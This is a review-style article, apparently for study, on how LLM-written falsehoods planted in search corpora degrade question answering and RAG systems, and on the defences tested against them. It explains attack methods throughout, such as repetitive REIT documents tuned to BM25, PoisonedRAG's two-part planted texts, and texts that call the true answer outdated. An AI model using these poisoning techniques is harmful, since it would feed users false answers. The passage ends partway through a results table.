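# Misinformation pollution: how LLM-generated falsehoods degrade open-domain question answering

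## What is misinformation pollution, and how does it reach an answer?

Open-domain question answering (ODQA) is the task of answering factual questions by searching a large document collection, or corpus, such as Wikipedia, a news archive or the open web. Misinformation pollution is the presence of false text in that corpus, especially false text written by language models. Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues introduced the concept in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) and measured its effect on several systems. Earlier researchers had mostly used Wikipedia as the corpus and assumed it was reliable, so a wrong answer meant that the system had missed or misread the right text. In a polluted corpus, a system can find a relevant text, read it correctly and still give a wrong answer because the text is false.

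### Retriever and reader

In the standard design, a retriever ranks passages, which are short pieces of documents, by their relevance to the question and returns the top *k*. A second model, the reader, produces an answer from those passages. The retriever is needed because a corpus is far too large for the reader. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each and give 20 to 100 as a usual value of *k*.

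For example, one question in the 2023 study asks what minimum effectiveness Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, hoped for in a COVID-19 vaccine in June 2020. Axios' report *Fauci* (2020) quoted him as willing to settle for a "70, 75% effective vaccine" in an interview that aired at the end of that month. According to CBS News' report *Fauci warns U.S. "unlikely" to reach herd immunity if too many refuse*, he would settle for this because such a vaccine would bring the country to the level of herd immunity. The study accepts "70 percent", "70 to 75" and "70 to 75 percent" as correct.

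Suppose the corpus contains these two reports and nothing false about the interview. The retriever ranks them near the top, among other vaccine stories from the same weeks. The reader finds the percentage Fauci hoped for and returns 70 percent. Even without false passages, the reader can confuse similar figures. Fox (2020), in *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better, FDA says*, reported on 30 June that the US drug regulator would require new vaccines to be at least 50% effective. That passage is true and close in topic and date, but it gives a different number, so the reader has to distinguish the regulator's minimum from the figure Fauci hoped for.

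### The same question with one false passage

Now someone adds a false article. For the 2023 study, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote one in which Fauci hopes for a vaccine "at least 50 percent effective". Whether this article changes the answer depends first on how highly it ranks.

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. For a passage *D* and a question *Q* the score is:

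score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words *q* of the question. Here f(q, D) is the number of times *q* occurs in passage D, |D| is the passage's length, avgdl is the average passage length in the corpus, and k₁ and b are constants. IDF is high for words that few passages contain. A passage therefore ranks well if it is short and repeats the question's words, especially the rare ones.

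The false article does well by this standard. Without its grammatical words, the question has eleven terms: June, 2020, minimum, effectiveness, COVID-19, vaccine, satisfy, Dr, Anthony, Fauci and hopes. The first sentence of GPT-3.5's article contains eight of them. The sentence in which Axios reports the true figure contains three (Anthony, Fauci and vaccine), partly because the journalist wrote "novel coronavirus" and did not need to name the month. Comparing two sentences does not give a full BM25 score, but the difference has a general cause. A writer who starts from the question tends to reuse its words, which a reporter who has never seen it has no reason to do.

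A dense retriever compares meanings instead. DPR, built by Karpukhin and colleagues, uses two trained networks, E_Q and E_P, to turn the question and each passage into vectors of 768 numbers, then scores each pair by the dot product, sim(q, p) = E_Q(q)ᵀE_P(p). It can match "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage, which a word-matching retriever would tend to miss. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

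The retriever's training, however, contains no signal about truth. Training raises the score of a passage that contains the known answer and lowers the scores of other passages. For three of their five question sets, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage containing the answer as the positive example. That is a sensible shortcut on Wikipedia. The network learns from it what a passage that answers the question looks like, and a sentence with 50 percent in place of the correct 70 percent looks much the same.

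Dense retrievers also respond to surface features. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that these retrievers rank passages higher when they are short, contain exact matches of names, repeat names or put information near the start. The researchers then compared a short passage that repeated the subject's name and gave a false answer with a true sentence that had four unrelated sentences on either side. The retrievers ranked the false passage higher in 100% of cases. The test was designed as a worst case, since a real corpus will often state the true fact in a short passage too.

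If both versions of Fauci's remark reach the top *k*, the reader has to choose between 70 and 50. An extractive reader, the older kind, copies a span of words from one of the passages. It is trained to find the span that best fits the question, but not to tell true passages from false ones.

### The same design in current systems

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) continues this design with a language model as the reader. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, kept the DPR retriever and replaced the extractive reader with a model that writes its answer. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately:

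p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The first factor is the retriever's relevance score for the passage, and the second is the probability that the model gives this answer after reading it. If a false passage has relevance 0.6 and a true one has 0.4, a model that always repeats the figure in the passage it reads will give the false answer with probability 0.6. The relevance score becomes confidence in the answer without any check on the facts. Most current systems drop the formula and put all the retrieved text into one prompt, but the retriever still decides what the model reads.

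Unlike an extractive reader, a language model has parametric knowledge, which lets it answer some questions from training alone. On Natural Questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, where an extractive reader would score zero. This knowledge could in principle also help a model reject a false passage.

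How often a model repeats a false passage depends heavily on the age of the fact. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave language models one false passage per question and told them to settle any conflict with the answer they believed correct. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the planted answer to 42.7% of questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, before its training cutoff. For events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoff, the rate was 92.0%. The test isolates the reading step, with no retriever and no true passage to compete with the false one, so a complete system may do better. Still, parametric knowledge offers the least protection on recent events, where a system most needs to search. A model with training data from after 2020 might well reject the false Fauci article, but no model in June 2020 could have had that data.

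### Deliberate and unintended falsehood

False text enters a corpus through disinformation or error. In disinformation, somebody decides on a false claim and produces text to support it. Researchers use the term "corpus poisoning" for deliberately inserting documents to change what a system retrieves or answers. Errors include the "hallucinations" of language models, which are false statements a model produces in response to an honest request.

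The Fauci question illustrates both. For the article above, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the false figure and asked for a supporting document. In a separate run, they asked only for a background document that would answer the question. GPT-3.5 again gave 50% as the figure that would satisfy Fauci, and described 70 to 75% as ideal. The retriever and the reader have no access to the motive behind a text, so the two articles pose the same problem for them. But someone spreading misinformation deliberately can choose the question and the wrong answer and tailor the wording to the retriever, whereas accidental errors occur wherever a model happens to be weak.

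Conflicting text is common even without an attacker. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues found that Google Search returned conflicting passages for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions. Polluting a searched corpus does not change the model, unlike contaminating training data, which puts false documents into the text the model learns from. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examine training data contamination in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

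### Exact match and relative drop

The usual measure of damage is exact match (EM). Rajpurkar and colleagues (2016) defined it for *SQuAD*, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. The measure is strict, so "at least 70 percent" would score zero on the Fauci question. It also treats all wrong answers alike. A fall in EM therefore shows that a system has become less accurate, but not that it now gives the answer an attacker wanted. Researchers measure that separately with an attack success rate.

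Studies report a fall in exact match (EM) either in percentage points or as a percentage of the clean score. A system that drops from 50 to 40 loses 10 points, or 20% of its clean score. One that drops from 20 to 10 also loses 10 points, but that is 50% of its clean score. Relative drops allow comparison between strong and weak systems, though they can make a small loss by a weak system look large.

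### The ContraQA study

Liangming Pan, Wenhu Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how false passages affect question answering before GPT-3.5 was available. They first posted the study as *ContraQA*, then published it in November 2023 as *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*. The figures here come from the 2023 version.

The researchers took one million Wikipedia paragraphs, including all the passages behind the SQuAD questions, and used BM25 to retrieve five passages per question for an extractive reader. They then added fake passages alongside the real ones. For one set, 104 crowdworkers rewrote passages for a dollar each, with instructions to change key facts and keep the text realistic. For the other sets, the researchers built BART-FG, a 406-million-parameter model that repeatedly blanks out a phrase and fills the gap with a different one. It produced one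 set by replacing named entities such as people, places and dates, and another by replacing grammatical phrases of any kind. For a third, targeted set, it replaced the words that answered the test questions.

The table gives the results for DeBERTa-V3, the strongest of the five readers. The last column shows how often the top-ranked passage contained a fabricated answer.

| Fakes in the corpus | Number of fakes | EM | Relative drop | Fabricated answer ranked first |
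|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.30 | – | – |
| Crowdworkers | 2,023 | 58.16 | 6.6% | 7.11% |
| BART-FG, phrases | 19,796 | 50.88 | 18.3% | 23.64% |
| BART-FG, named entities | 18,233 | 48.74 | 21.8% | 21.33% |
| All three sets above | about 40,000 | 48.14 | 22.7% | 26.53% |
| BART-FG, targeted | 10,101 | 29.52 | 52.6% | 46.60% |

Targeting mattered more than volume. The 10,101 targeted fakes lowered scores by more than twice as many points as the 18,233 fakes with new named entities, and pooling all the untargeted fakes lowered scores only slightly more than the named-entity fakes alone. The real passage stayed in the top five about equally often in the targeted and named-entity corpora (45.70% and 48.88% of questions), but the competing passages differed in content. An untargeted fake may alter a fact that the question does not ask about, and then it does little harm even at the top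 of the ranking.

The table does not support a comparison between human and machine writers, because the crowdworkers supplied one fake per passage and BART-FG supplied about nine in the named-entity set. With a single fake in the corpus, the real passage stayed in the top five for 74.21% of questions, against 75.97% on the clean corpus, whereas nine near-copies can fill all five places. Liangming Pan and colleagues also ran a more even test, giving the reader the real passage, one human fake and one fake from each of BART-FG's two untargeted methods. Most of the reader's wrong answers came from the machine-written fakes, but this doesn't necessarily show that BART-FG wrote more convincingly. In its named-entity mode, it replaced every name and date it identified, and most SQuAD answers are named entities, so it probably changed the relevant fact more often than the crowdworkers did.

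Fake passages also lowered people's scores. On 500 questions, crowdworkers' exact match (EM) was 86.57 when they read the real passage with three unrelated ones, but 69.13 when the three extra passages were fakes. DeBERTa-V3's EM fell from 87.25 to 75.00 with the same change.

A better retriever did not solve the problem either. ColBERT-V2, a dense retriever, led to more accurate answers than BM25 on the clean corpus, with an EM of 67.54, but it lost a larger share of that accuracy under every kind of pollution and fell to 28.93 with the targeted fakes. The researchers suggest that a more accurate retriever also finds more of the false passages that look relevant. This may not hold for dense retrievers in general, since the systems with BM25 usually lost more in the 2023 study.

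## What did the 2023 study find, and which of its defences worked?

For *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Yikang Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one document for every question in two test sets. They added the documents to the corpus, ran four question-answering systems on it and compared the scores with those on the clean corpus. They produced the documents in four ways, which they call settings:

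- GENREAD: the researchers asked for a background document that answers the question and supplied no false claim. Any falsehood is GPT-3.5's own error.
- CTRLGEN: they supplied a false answer and asked for a document in support of it.
- REVISE: they supplied a real article and asked for the smallest changes that would make it support the false answer.
- REIT: they asked for the false answer in ten different wordings. The result is a list of near-identical sentences, meant to mislead a machine and not a person.

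The two Fauci articles described earlier came from GENREAD and CTRLGEN. For REVISE, GPT-3.5 took a report on an early trial of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, changed a 98 percent success rate to 50 percent, and falsely wrote that Fauci had hoped for at least 50 percent.

GPT-3.5 also supplied the false answers. For each question, the researchers had it write five short, plausible wrong answers, then randomly picked one that matched no accepted answer. They estimated that a 200-word document cost one to four US cents, or $15 to $60 for 1,500 questions. The version of GPT-3.5 they used, text-davinci-003, cost about ten times as much as the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so an attacker could have paid less.

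The first test set, NQ-1500, is a random sample of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, with a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus. The second, CovidNews, has 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news in 2020. The researchers filtered them from a larger set of questions about news articles in *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022). People wrote some of those questions and a language model wrote the rest. Each has three reference answers, which is why the Fauci question accepts three.

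Each system paired BM25 or DPR with one of two readers. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a reader trained on Natural Questions, encodes each passage separately and then writes one answer from all of them. It read 100 passages per question. GPT-3.5, which also served as a reader, could take only ten because of its input limit.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives exact match (EM) for each system. The last column is the relative drop under REIT.

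| Test set | System | Clean | GENREAD | CTRLGEN | REVISE | REIT | Drop, REIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-1500 | DPR + FiD | 49.73 | 47.40 | 42.27 | 42.80 | 30.53 | 39% |
| NQ-1500 | BM25 + FiD | 41.20 | 39.27 | 32.87 | 32.40 | 14.60 | 65% |
| NQ-1500 | DPR + GPT-3.5 | 37.13 | 35.07 | 30.07 | 27.33 | 23.67 | 36% |
| NQ-1500 | BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 28.20 | 28.33 | 22.60 | 19.20 | 3.53 | 87% |
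| CovidNews | DPR + FiD | 23.60 | 20.14 | 15.65 | 19.30 | 11.73 | 50% |
| CovidNews | BM25 + FiD | 29.01 | 18.93 | 13.47 | 23.13 | 9.07 | 69% |
| CovidNews | DPR + GPT-3.5 | 20.47 | 16.75 | 13.75 | 15.38 | 9.32 | 54% |
| CovidNews | BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 32.59 | 19.80 | 13.40 | 24.67 | 8.60 | 74% |

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* reports in its abstract that misinformation reduced question-answering performance by "up to 87%". That is the largest drop in the paper's table, and it occurred in the system with the lowest score on NQ-1500 before misinformation was added. The system with the highest clean score on that set, DPR with FiD, lost 39%. But a higher clean score did not always mean a smaller loss. BM25 with GPT-3.5 had the highest clean score on CovidNews and lost 74% of it.

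GENREAD did little harm on NQ-1500, where it reduced the performance of DPR with FiD by 5% and left that of BM25 with GPT-3.5 unchanged. On CovidNews, performance fell by 15% for DPR with FiD and by 35% and 39% for the two systems with BM25. GPT-3.5's unintentional errors hurt those two systems more than REVISE's deliberately altered articles did. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned Wikipedia's subjects better than the news because its training relied heavily on Wikipedia.

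These figures describe targeted questions, since every test question had its own document in the corpus. If an attacker targeted one question in a hundred, the 19-point loss of DPR with FiD under REIT would average about 0.2 points across all questions, though anyone who asked a targeted question would still face the full risk.

EM treats all wrong answers alike, so the scores also do not show how often a system gave the planted answer. EM also penalises long answers, which is a particular problem for GPT-3.5. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked answers to 301 Natural Questions items by hand. The same version of GPT-3.5, working without passages or example answers, scored 12.6% by EM and 71.4% by human judgement, while FiD scored 47.8% and 64.8%. The 2023 study's prompts asked for an answer in a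 few words, which probably narrows the gap, but GPT-3.5 may still have been a better reader than its clean scores suggest. Comparing one reader's scores before and after pollution is therefore safer than comparing GPT-3.5 with FiD.

### Why so few passages did so much harm

The added passages made up roughly 0.01% of the Wikipedia corpus and 0.1% of the news corpus, but both retrievers often found them. The next table gives the percentage of questions with at least one GPT-3.5 passage among the top ten.

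| Test set and retriever | GENREAD | CTRLGEN | REVISE | REIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-1500, DPR | 63.07 | 49.67 | 67.07 | 48.93 |
| NQ-1500, BM25 | 57.87 | 29.40 | 72.53 | 96.80 |
| CovidNews, DPR | 25.49 | 18.64 | 40.42 | 54.69 |
| CovidNews, BM25 | 49.27 | 75.63 | 60.67 | 94.40 |

The BM25 formula explains the figures above 90% for REIT. A REIT document restates the question's words in sentence after sentence. On NQ-1500 these documents came to about two passages each, so one passage held around five restatements. In a passage of average length, with k₁ at 0.9, a question word that occurs once adds its IDF to the score, while one that occurs five times adds 1.61 times its IDF (5 × 1.9 / 5.9). A genuine article may repeat one or two of the question's words that often, but it is unlikely to repeat nearly all of them.

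Ranking doesn't fully explain the harm. On NQ-1500, DPR put a REIT passage in the top ten less often than a REVISE passage, yet REIT did more harm to both systems that used DPR. DPR gave GPT-3.5 at least one CTRLGEN passage for 49.67% of questions and at least one REIT passage for a similar 48.93%, but GPT-3.5 lost 7.06 points under CTRLGEN and 13.46 under REIT.

The researchers' explanation is that readers learn to extract answers from plausible evidence, and REIT supplies a lot of it. The number of passages may account for some of the difference, because the REIT documents yielded about 3,000 passages on NQ-1500 and the CTRLGEN documents about 1,700. A reader given one REIT passage may well have been given a second. On CovidNews, REIT had an advantage in retrieval as well as reading, because DPR retrieved its passages more often than those of any other setting.

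### Questions with little true evidence

In 12 of the 16 pairings of system and setting, the relative drop was larger on CovidNews than on NQ-1500. The researchers attribute this to weaker true evidence in the news corpus. When they retrieved 100 passages per question with DPR, at least one passage contained an accepted answer for 57.8% of CovidNews questions, compared with 82.7% of NQ-1500 questions. The first such passage ranked 17.76 on average for CovidNews, compared with 8.08 for NQ-1500. A reader model limited to ten passages would therefore often receive a false passage about a news event without a true one.

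Some of this weakness may come from the retriever. The study's DPR model was trained on question sets that included Natural Questions, and on the clean news corpus both readers answered better with BM25, so DPR probably missed true passages in that corpus. The two test sets also differ in subject and in how their questions were created, so comparing well-documented and thinly documented questions within one corpus would give stronger evidence.

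Later work on live systems suggests the same. Researchers call a topic with little credible coverage a "data void". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) examined why some chatbots refer to disinformation sites linked to the Kremlin. Its small-scale analysis found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the chatbots by flooding the web, and suggested gaps in credible information as a possible cause. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested this weakness directly by constructing 56 data voids and writing web pages to fill them. It adds that such topics are unlikely to have been in a model's training data, so the model has little parametric knowledge to check a false page against.

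### Telling machine text from human text

If people could spot the false documents, a site's editors might remove them before a retriever found them. The researchers asked three college students to judge whether a machine or a person had written each of 100 documents, a mixture of CTRLGEN articles and Wikipedia passages. Their average accuracy was 57%, a little better than guessing. All three students improved in the second half, so a reader new to such text might do worse.

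The study did not test its claim that REIT is easier for people to notice, because the students saw no REIT documents, although a list of ten near-identical sentences does look odd. The abstract also draws a wider contrast between what persuades people and what persuades machines, but the students did not judge whether a text was true. The earlier experiment by Liangming Pan and colleagues came closer to that, since its crowdworkers had to answer questions from a mixture of real and fake passages.

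Experience with language models seems to matter a great deal in recognising their writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested people on articles from newer models in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones. Five who often wrote with such models did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

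The first of the 2023 study's three defences was a classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, that detects machine-written passages automatically. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen machine-written passage higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After training on 12,000 passages from the same polluted search results, the classifier scored 99.7 on CTRLGEN, 91.4 on REVISE and 99.8 on REIT. When the researchers trained it on other Wikipedia-style text by GPT-3, the scores fell to 64.8, 50.7 and 52.6. The second test is closer to the situation of an operator who does not know which model or prompt an attacker uses. The study does not report EM for a system with the classifier in place, so the classifier's effect on answers is unknown.

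Detectors have improved since. Pangram, the best commercial detector that Russell and colleagues tested, found at least 98% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged under 3% of the human-written ones. Binoculars, an open-source detector, found every GPT-4o article at one setting but only 6.7% of the articles from a later OpenAI model that had been rewritten to sound human.

Even a perfect detector of machine-generated text would not fully protect against misinformation, because it would discard accurate summaries by language models and keep false articles by people. It would discard the GENREAD passages, for example, though many of them were presumably correct. On NQ-1500, DPR placed a GENREAD passage in the top ten for 63% of questions, yet the scores hardly changed.

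### Warnings and voting

The other two defences change how the reader handles retrieved passages. The researchers tested both on NQ-1500 with DPR and GPT-3.5, a combination that scored 37.13 on the clean corpus.

| Setting | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLGEN | 30.07 | 32.53 | 33.33 |
| REVISE | 27.33 | 25.47 | 30.67 |
| REIT | 23.67 | 23.67 | 29.00 |

The warning was a sentence in the prompt telling GPT-3.5 that some passages might mislead it. It helped under CTRLGEN, hurt under REVISE and made no difference under REIT, for an average gain of 0.2 points. The researchers also compared five wordings of the warning on 300 sampled questions. Average scores ranged from 26.33 to 28.22, a larger difference than the average gain from adding the warning. A general warning gives the model no way to work out which passages are false.

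For the voting defence, the researchers sorted the retrieved passages into groups by relevance, had GPT-3.5 answer from each group separately, and took the most common answer. With *k* groups and answers a₁ to a_k, the chosen answer is:

a_v = argmax over a_j of Σ I(a_i = a_j)

The sum runs over all *k* answers, and I is 1 when two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. The formula counts how many groups gave each answer and picks the most common one.

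GPT-3.5 could read fifty passages about the Fauci question in five groups of ten, split by rank, with one vote per group. If all the false passages are in the top group, it may answer 50 percent from that group and 70 percent from the other four, which each contain a true report. The true answer then wins by four votes to one, whereas GPT-3.5 would have answered 50 percent if it had read only the top ten passages. But if the false passages are at ranks 3, 14 and 27, GPT-3.5 may answer 50 percent from three groups and 70 percent from two, in which case the false answer wins.

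The vote can fail even when most groups' answers come from a true report. If two groups produce the false answer "50 percent" and the other three produce "70 percent", "70 to 75" and "at least 70 percent", counting only identical wording as a match gives the false answer two votes and each true version one. To avoid this, a system would have to treat equivalent answers as the same.

Of the two defences, only voting helped in every setting. It recovered 46% of the lost points under CTRLGEN, 34% under REVISE and 40% under REIT. The comparison somewhat favours voting, however. The study's results table labels the baseline as FiD with fifty passages, but the baseline scores are identical to those of GPT-3.5 with ten. Voting used fifty passages, so it had five times as much text. Some of the gain may come from true passages below the top ten, and a fair test would also run the vote on the clean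 corpus. Voting also takes more compute, because the reader runs once per group.

The test was also fairly easy for a voting system because the researchers planted only one document per question. On NQ-1500, that document came to one or two passages, so its false text could rarely reach three groups. An attacker who knew about the vote could plant more. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that in debates among five language-model agents, voting was safer than discussion until consensus when a minority of the agents had received false passages, but less safe when a majority had.

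Yikang Pan and colleagues also tried giving the reader more passages at once, hoping that true text would dilute the false. The relative drop in EM barely changed, and sometimes grew. They link this to earlier evidence that readers rely on a few highly relevant passages, however many they receive. Extra passages at rank 60 or 70 don't remove a false one at rank 2. Voting differs because it makes the reader answer from the lower-ranked passages too.

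Weller, Khan and colleagues later revised *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) to include a comparison with this defence, which they describe as providing "only minor gains". They had GPT-3 reword each question about ten times and searched with every version, to reach pages that an attacker might have missed. They then compared a plain majority vote over the answers with their own method, which keeps the answer to the original question if it appears in more than five retrieved passages. Otherwise, it takes a vote among the reworded questions whose answers pass the same check.

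This beat the plain vote by up to 19.4 points of EM on TriviaQA. The check depends on correct text outnumbering false text, and an attacker could pass it by planting six passages with the same wrong answer. Weller and colleagues tested questions about well-known subjects, which Wikipedia mentions on many pages. They expect the method to work less well for subjects that appear less often, because a search would find fewer correct passages.

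## How have deliberate poisoning and the defences against it developed since?

Yikang Pan and colleagues measured how many correct answers a system lost to pollution. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an attacker could make a system give a particular false answer. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus, but cannot read the rest of the corpus or query the system's language model.

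### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must return the planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the language model to the false answer on its own. These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would rank very highly but give the model no false answer to copy, while a persuasive false article may rank too low to reach the model. They therefore gave each planted text one part aimed at the retriever and another aimed at the model.

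They also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions. Texts that only repeated the question took all five places in the search results, but the system gave the false answer to only 3% of questions. Texts with only the false account, which resemble the CTRLGEN documents of the 2023 study, took about half the places, and the system gave the false answer to 69% of questions. With both parts, that rose to 97%.

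That last figure comes from a test with 100 short-answer questions, five planted texts per question and a corpus of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The reader was PaLM 2, a Google language model. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly. A larger corpus gave little protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for 95% of questions.

Two simple defences were insufficient. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%. The other defence filtered out texts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written the false accounts in fluent English. A filter strict enough to catch most of them would also have discarded many genuine texts.

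Zou and colleagues call PoisonedRAG the first "knowledge corruption attack" on RAG, which is true only in a narrow sense. Liangming Pan and colleagues had already targeted chosen questions in 2021, though with extractive readers, and the 2023 study's systems with GPT-3.5 as a reader were effectively RAG systems. PoisonedRAG added the explicit conditions and a direct measure of the attacker's control. Zou and colleagues also distinguish it from a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, which used meaningless strings of characters. The retriever returned those strings, but they produced the chosen false answer for only 1% of questions.

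### Attack success rate and exact match

The attack success rate is the percentage of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Unlike the loss in EM, it does not count refusals or other wrong answers.

Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the response. This avoids EM's problem with full sentences, but it also counts responses that mention the false answer in order to reject it. When the researchers checked the responses by hand, the success rate for PaLM 2 was 98%, almost the same as the automatic figure. For GPT-4 it was 92%, compared with an automatic figure of 97%.

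A response can count as both correct and successfully attacked. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o in which 32.60% of responses contained the correct answer and the attack succeeded for 88.20%. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both the correct answer and the attacker's. A high attack success rate therefore does not always mean that a user would believe the falsehood.

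### Must planted texts outnumber true ones?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the passages the model reads. The original test did favour the attacker. The model read five passages per question, the attacker planted five, and about 96% of the passages read were planted. For at least roughly four in five questions, the model read only planted text. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, the success rate fell once the model read more than five passages.

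However, experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the objection is too strong. With only one planted text among the five passages, PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 52% to 69% of Natural Questions items, depending on the language model. One reason may be that passages supporting the correct answer are often scarce too. On a clean corpus, the researchers found fewer than three such passages in the top five for most of the 50 questions they checked.

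Their own attack also uses a single text, which presents the correct answer as out of date. It succeeded for 85% to 97% of questions. Adding passages with the correct answer to the model's input cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but cut the new attack's only from 97% to 80%. Such passages give much less protection when the false text supplies a reason to disregard them.

### Splitting and reranking

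Many current systems split documents into short chunks before indexing them. They also use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's results before they reach the reader. Nie and colleagues tested whether planted texts survive these steps. They compared PoisonedRAG with two later attacks, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, and with their own attack, redesigned for such systems. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

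| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| Redesigned attack | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The researchers attribute the failures to a mismatch between the text an attacker optimises and the chunks a system ranks. Splitting a document can separate the text that gets it retrieved from the text that states the false answer, and a reranker gives higher scores to passages that answer the question on their own. The redesigned attack makes each chunk self-contained. Its success rate with GPT-4o still varied from 70% to 94%, depending on the size of the chunks and how the system turned them into vectors.

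The redesigned attack requires the attacker to know more about the system. In the main tests, the attacker has models of the same type as the system's own, whereas PoisonedRAG achieved its 97% without access to the retriever. The steep fall for PoisonedRAG also needs replication. Its original false accounts were about 30 words long and stated the answer outright. Text like that would usually fit within the largest chunks tested (512 characters), and it is close to what the researchers say rerankers rank highly.

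Nie and colleagues' evidence that the redesign works is stronger than their explanation of why. They describe consistency with the reranker as the most important component, but their table shows a larger fall when they removed the component for coherence within a chunk.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) groups defences by the stage at which they act, from retrieval to tracing an error back to its source. Defences also rest on different assumptions about false text, and these determine which attacks they miss.

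RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes that planted passages are a minority. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only one answer, and the system then combines the answers. This resembles the 2023 voting defence with one passage per group.

That isolation makes a guarantee possible, but only with a limit on the number of planted passages among those retrieved. A simple vote shows why. Suppose that on clean passages the correct answer gets *v* votes and the most common wrong answer gets *w*. Each planted passage can take at most one vote from the correct answer and add at most one to a wrong answer. With *m* planted passages, the correct answer is certain to win if:

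v − w > 2m

If seven of ten passages support the correct answer and one supports a wrong one, the correct answer leads by six votes and the system can withstand any two planted passages. But if only two of five passages support the correct answer, as for many of the questions Zhang and colleagues checked, the lead is at most two, and a simple vote cannot guarantee the correct answer against even one planted passage. If all the retrieved passages are planted, as they usually were in PoisonedRAG's main test, no way of combining the answers can recover the correct one.

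### MIRAGE

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, rely on agreement between individual claims. Preslav Nakov, a co-author of the 2023 study, also worked on this one. The method assumes that independent sources repeat true claims, while false claims contradict one another and the truth. It has five steps:

1. The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs claims from different passages that share enough words. A natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, then links them.
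3. It searches for evidence against up to eight of the claims.
4. It scores the claims and removes those that fit badly with the rest.
5. It checks the claims that remain. If they come from at least two websites, and no more than 98% of the links between them are contradictions, the language model answers from these claims alone. Otherwise the model ignores all the retrieved text and answers from parametric knowledge.

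The score of a claim *c* in step 4 is:

s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + 0.5 · trust + 0.3 · relevance

Here n(c) is the number of claims that support *c*. Trust depends on the type of website, from 0.2 for forums to 0.9 for Wikipedia, and relevance is the retriever's score, up to 1. A first supporting claim raises a claim's score by 0.69, while coming from Wikipedia instead of a forum raises it by only 0.35, so agreement counts for more than reputation. To choose a consistent set of claims, the system totals their scores and the strengths of all supporting links, then subtracts the strengths of all contradictions. It keeps removing claims as long as the total rises.

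Eletter and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that need long answers. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each genuine passage with at least one factual error, then replaced half or all of the 20 retrieved passages with the altered versions. EM does not suit long answers, so they used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against a web search. The table gives average scores with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Astute RAG is a defence that combines retrieved text with the model's own knowledge.

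| System | Half polluted | Fully polluted |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.88 | 75.88 |
| RAG without a defence | 53.88 | 39.87 |
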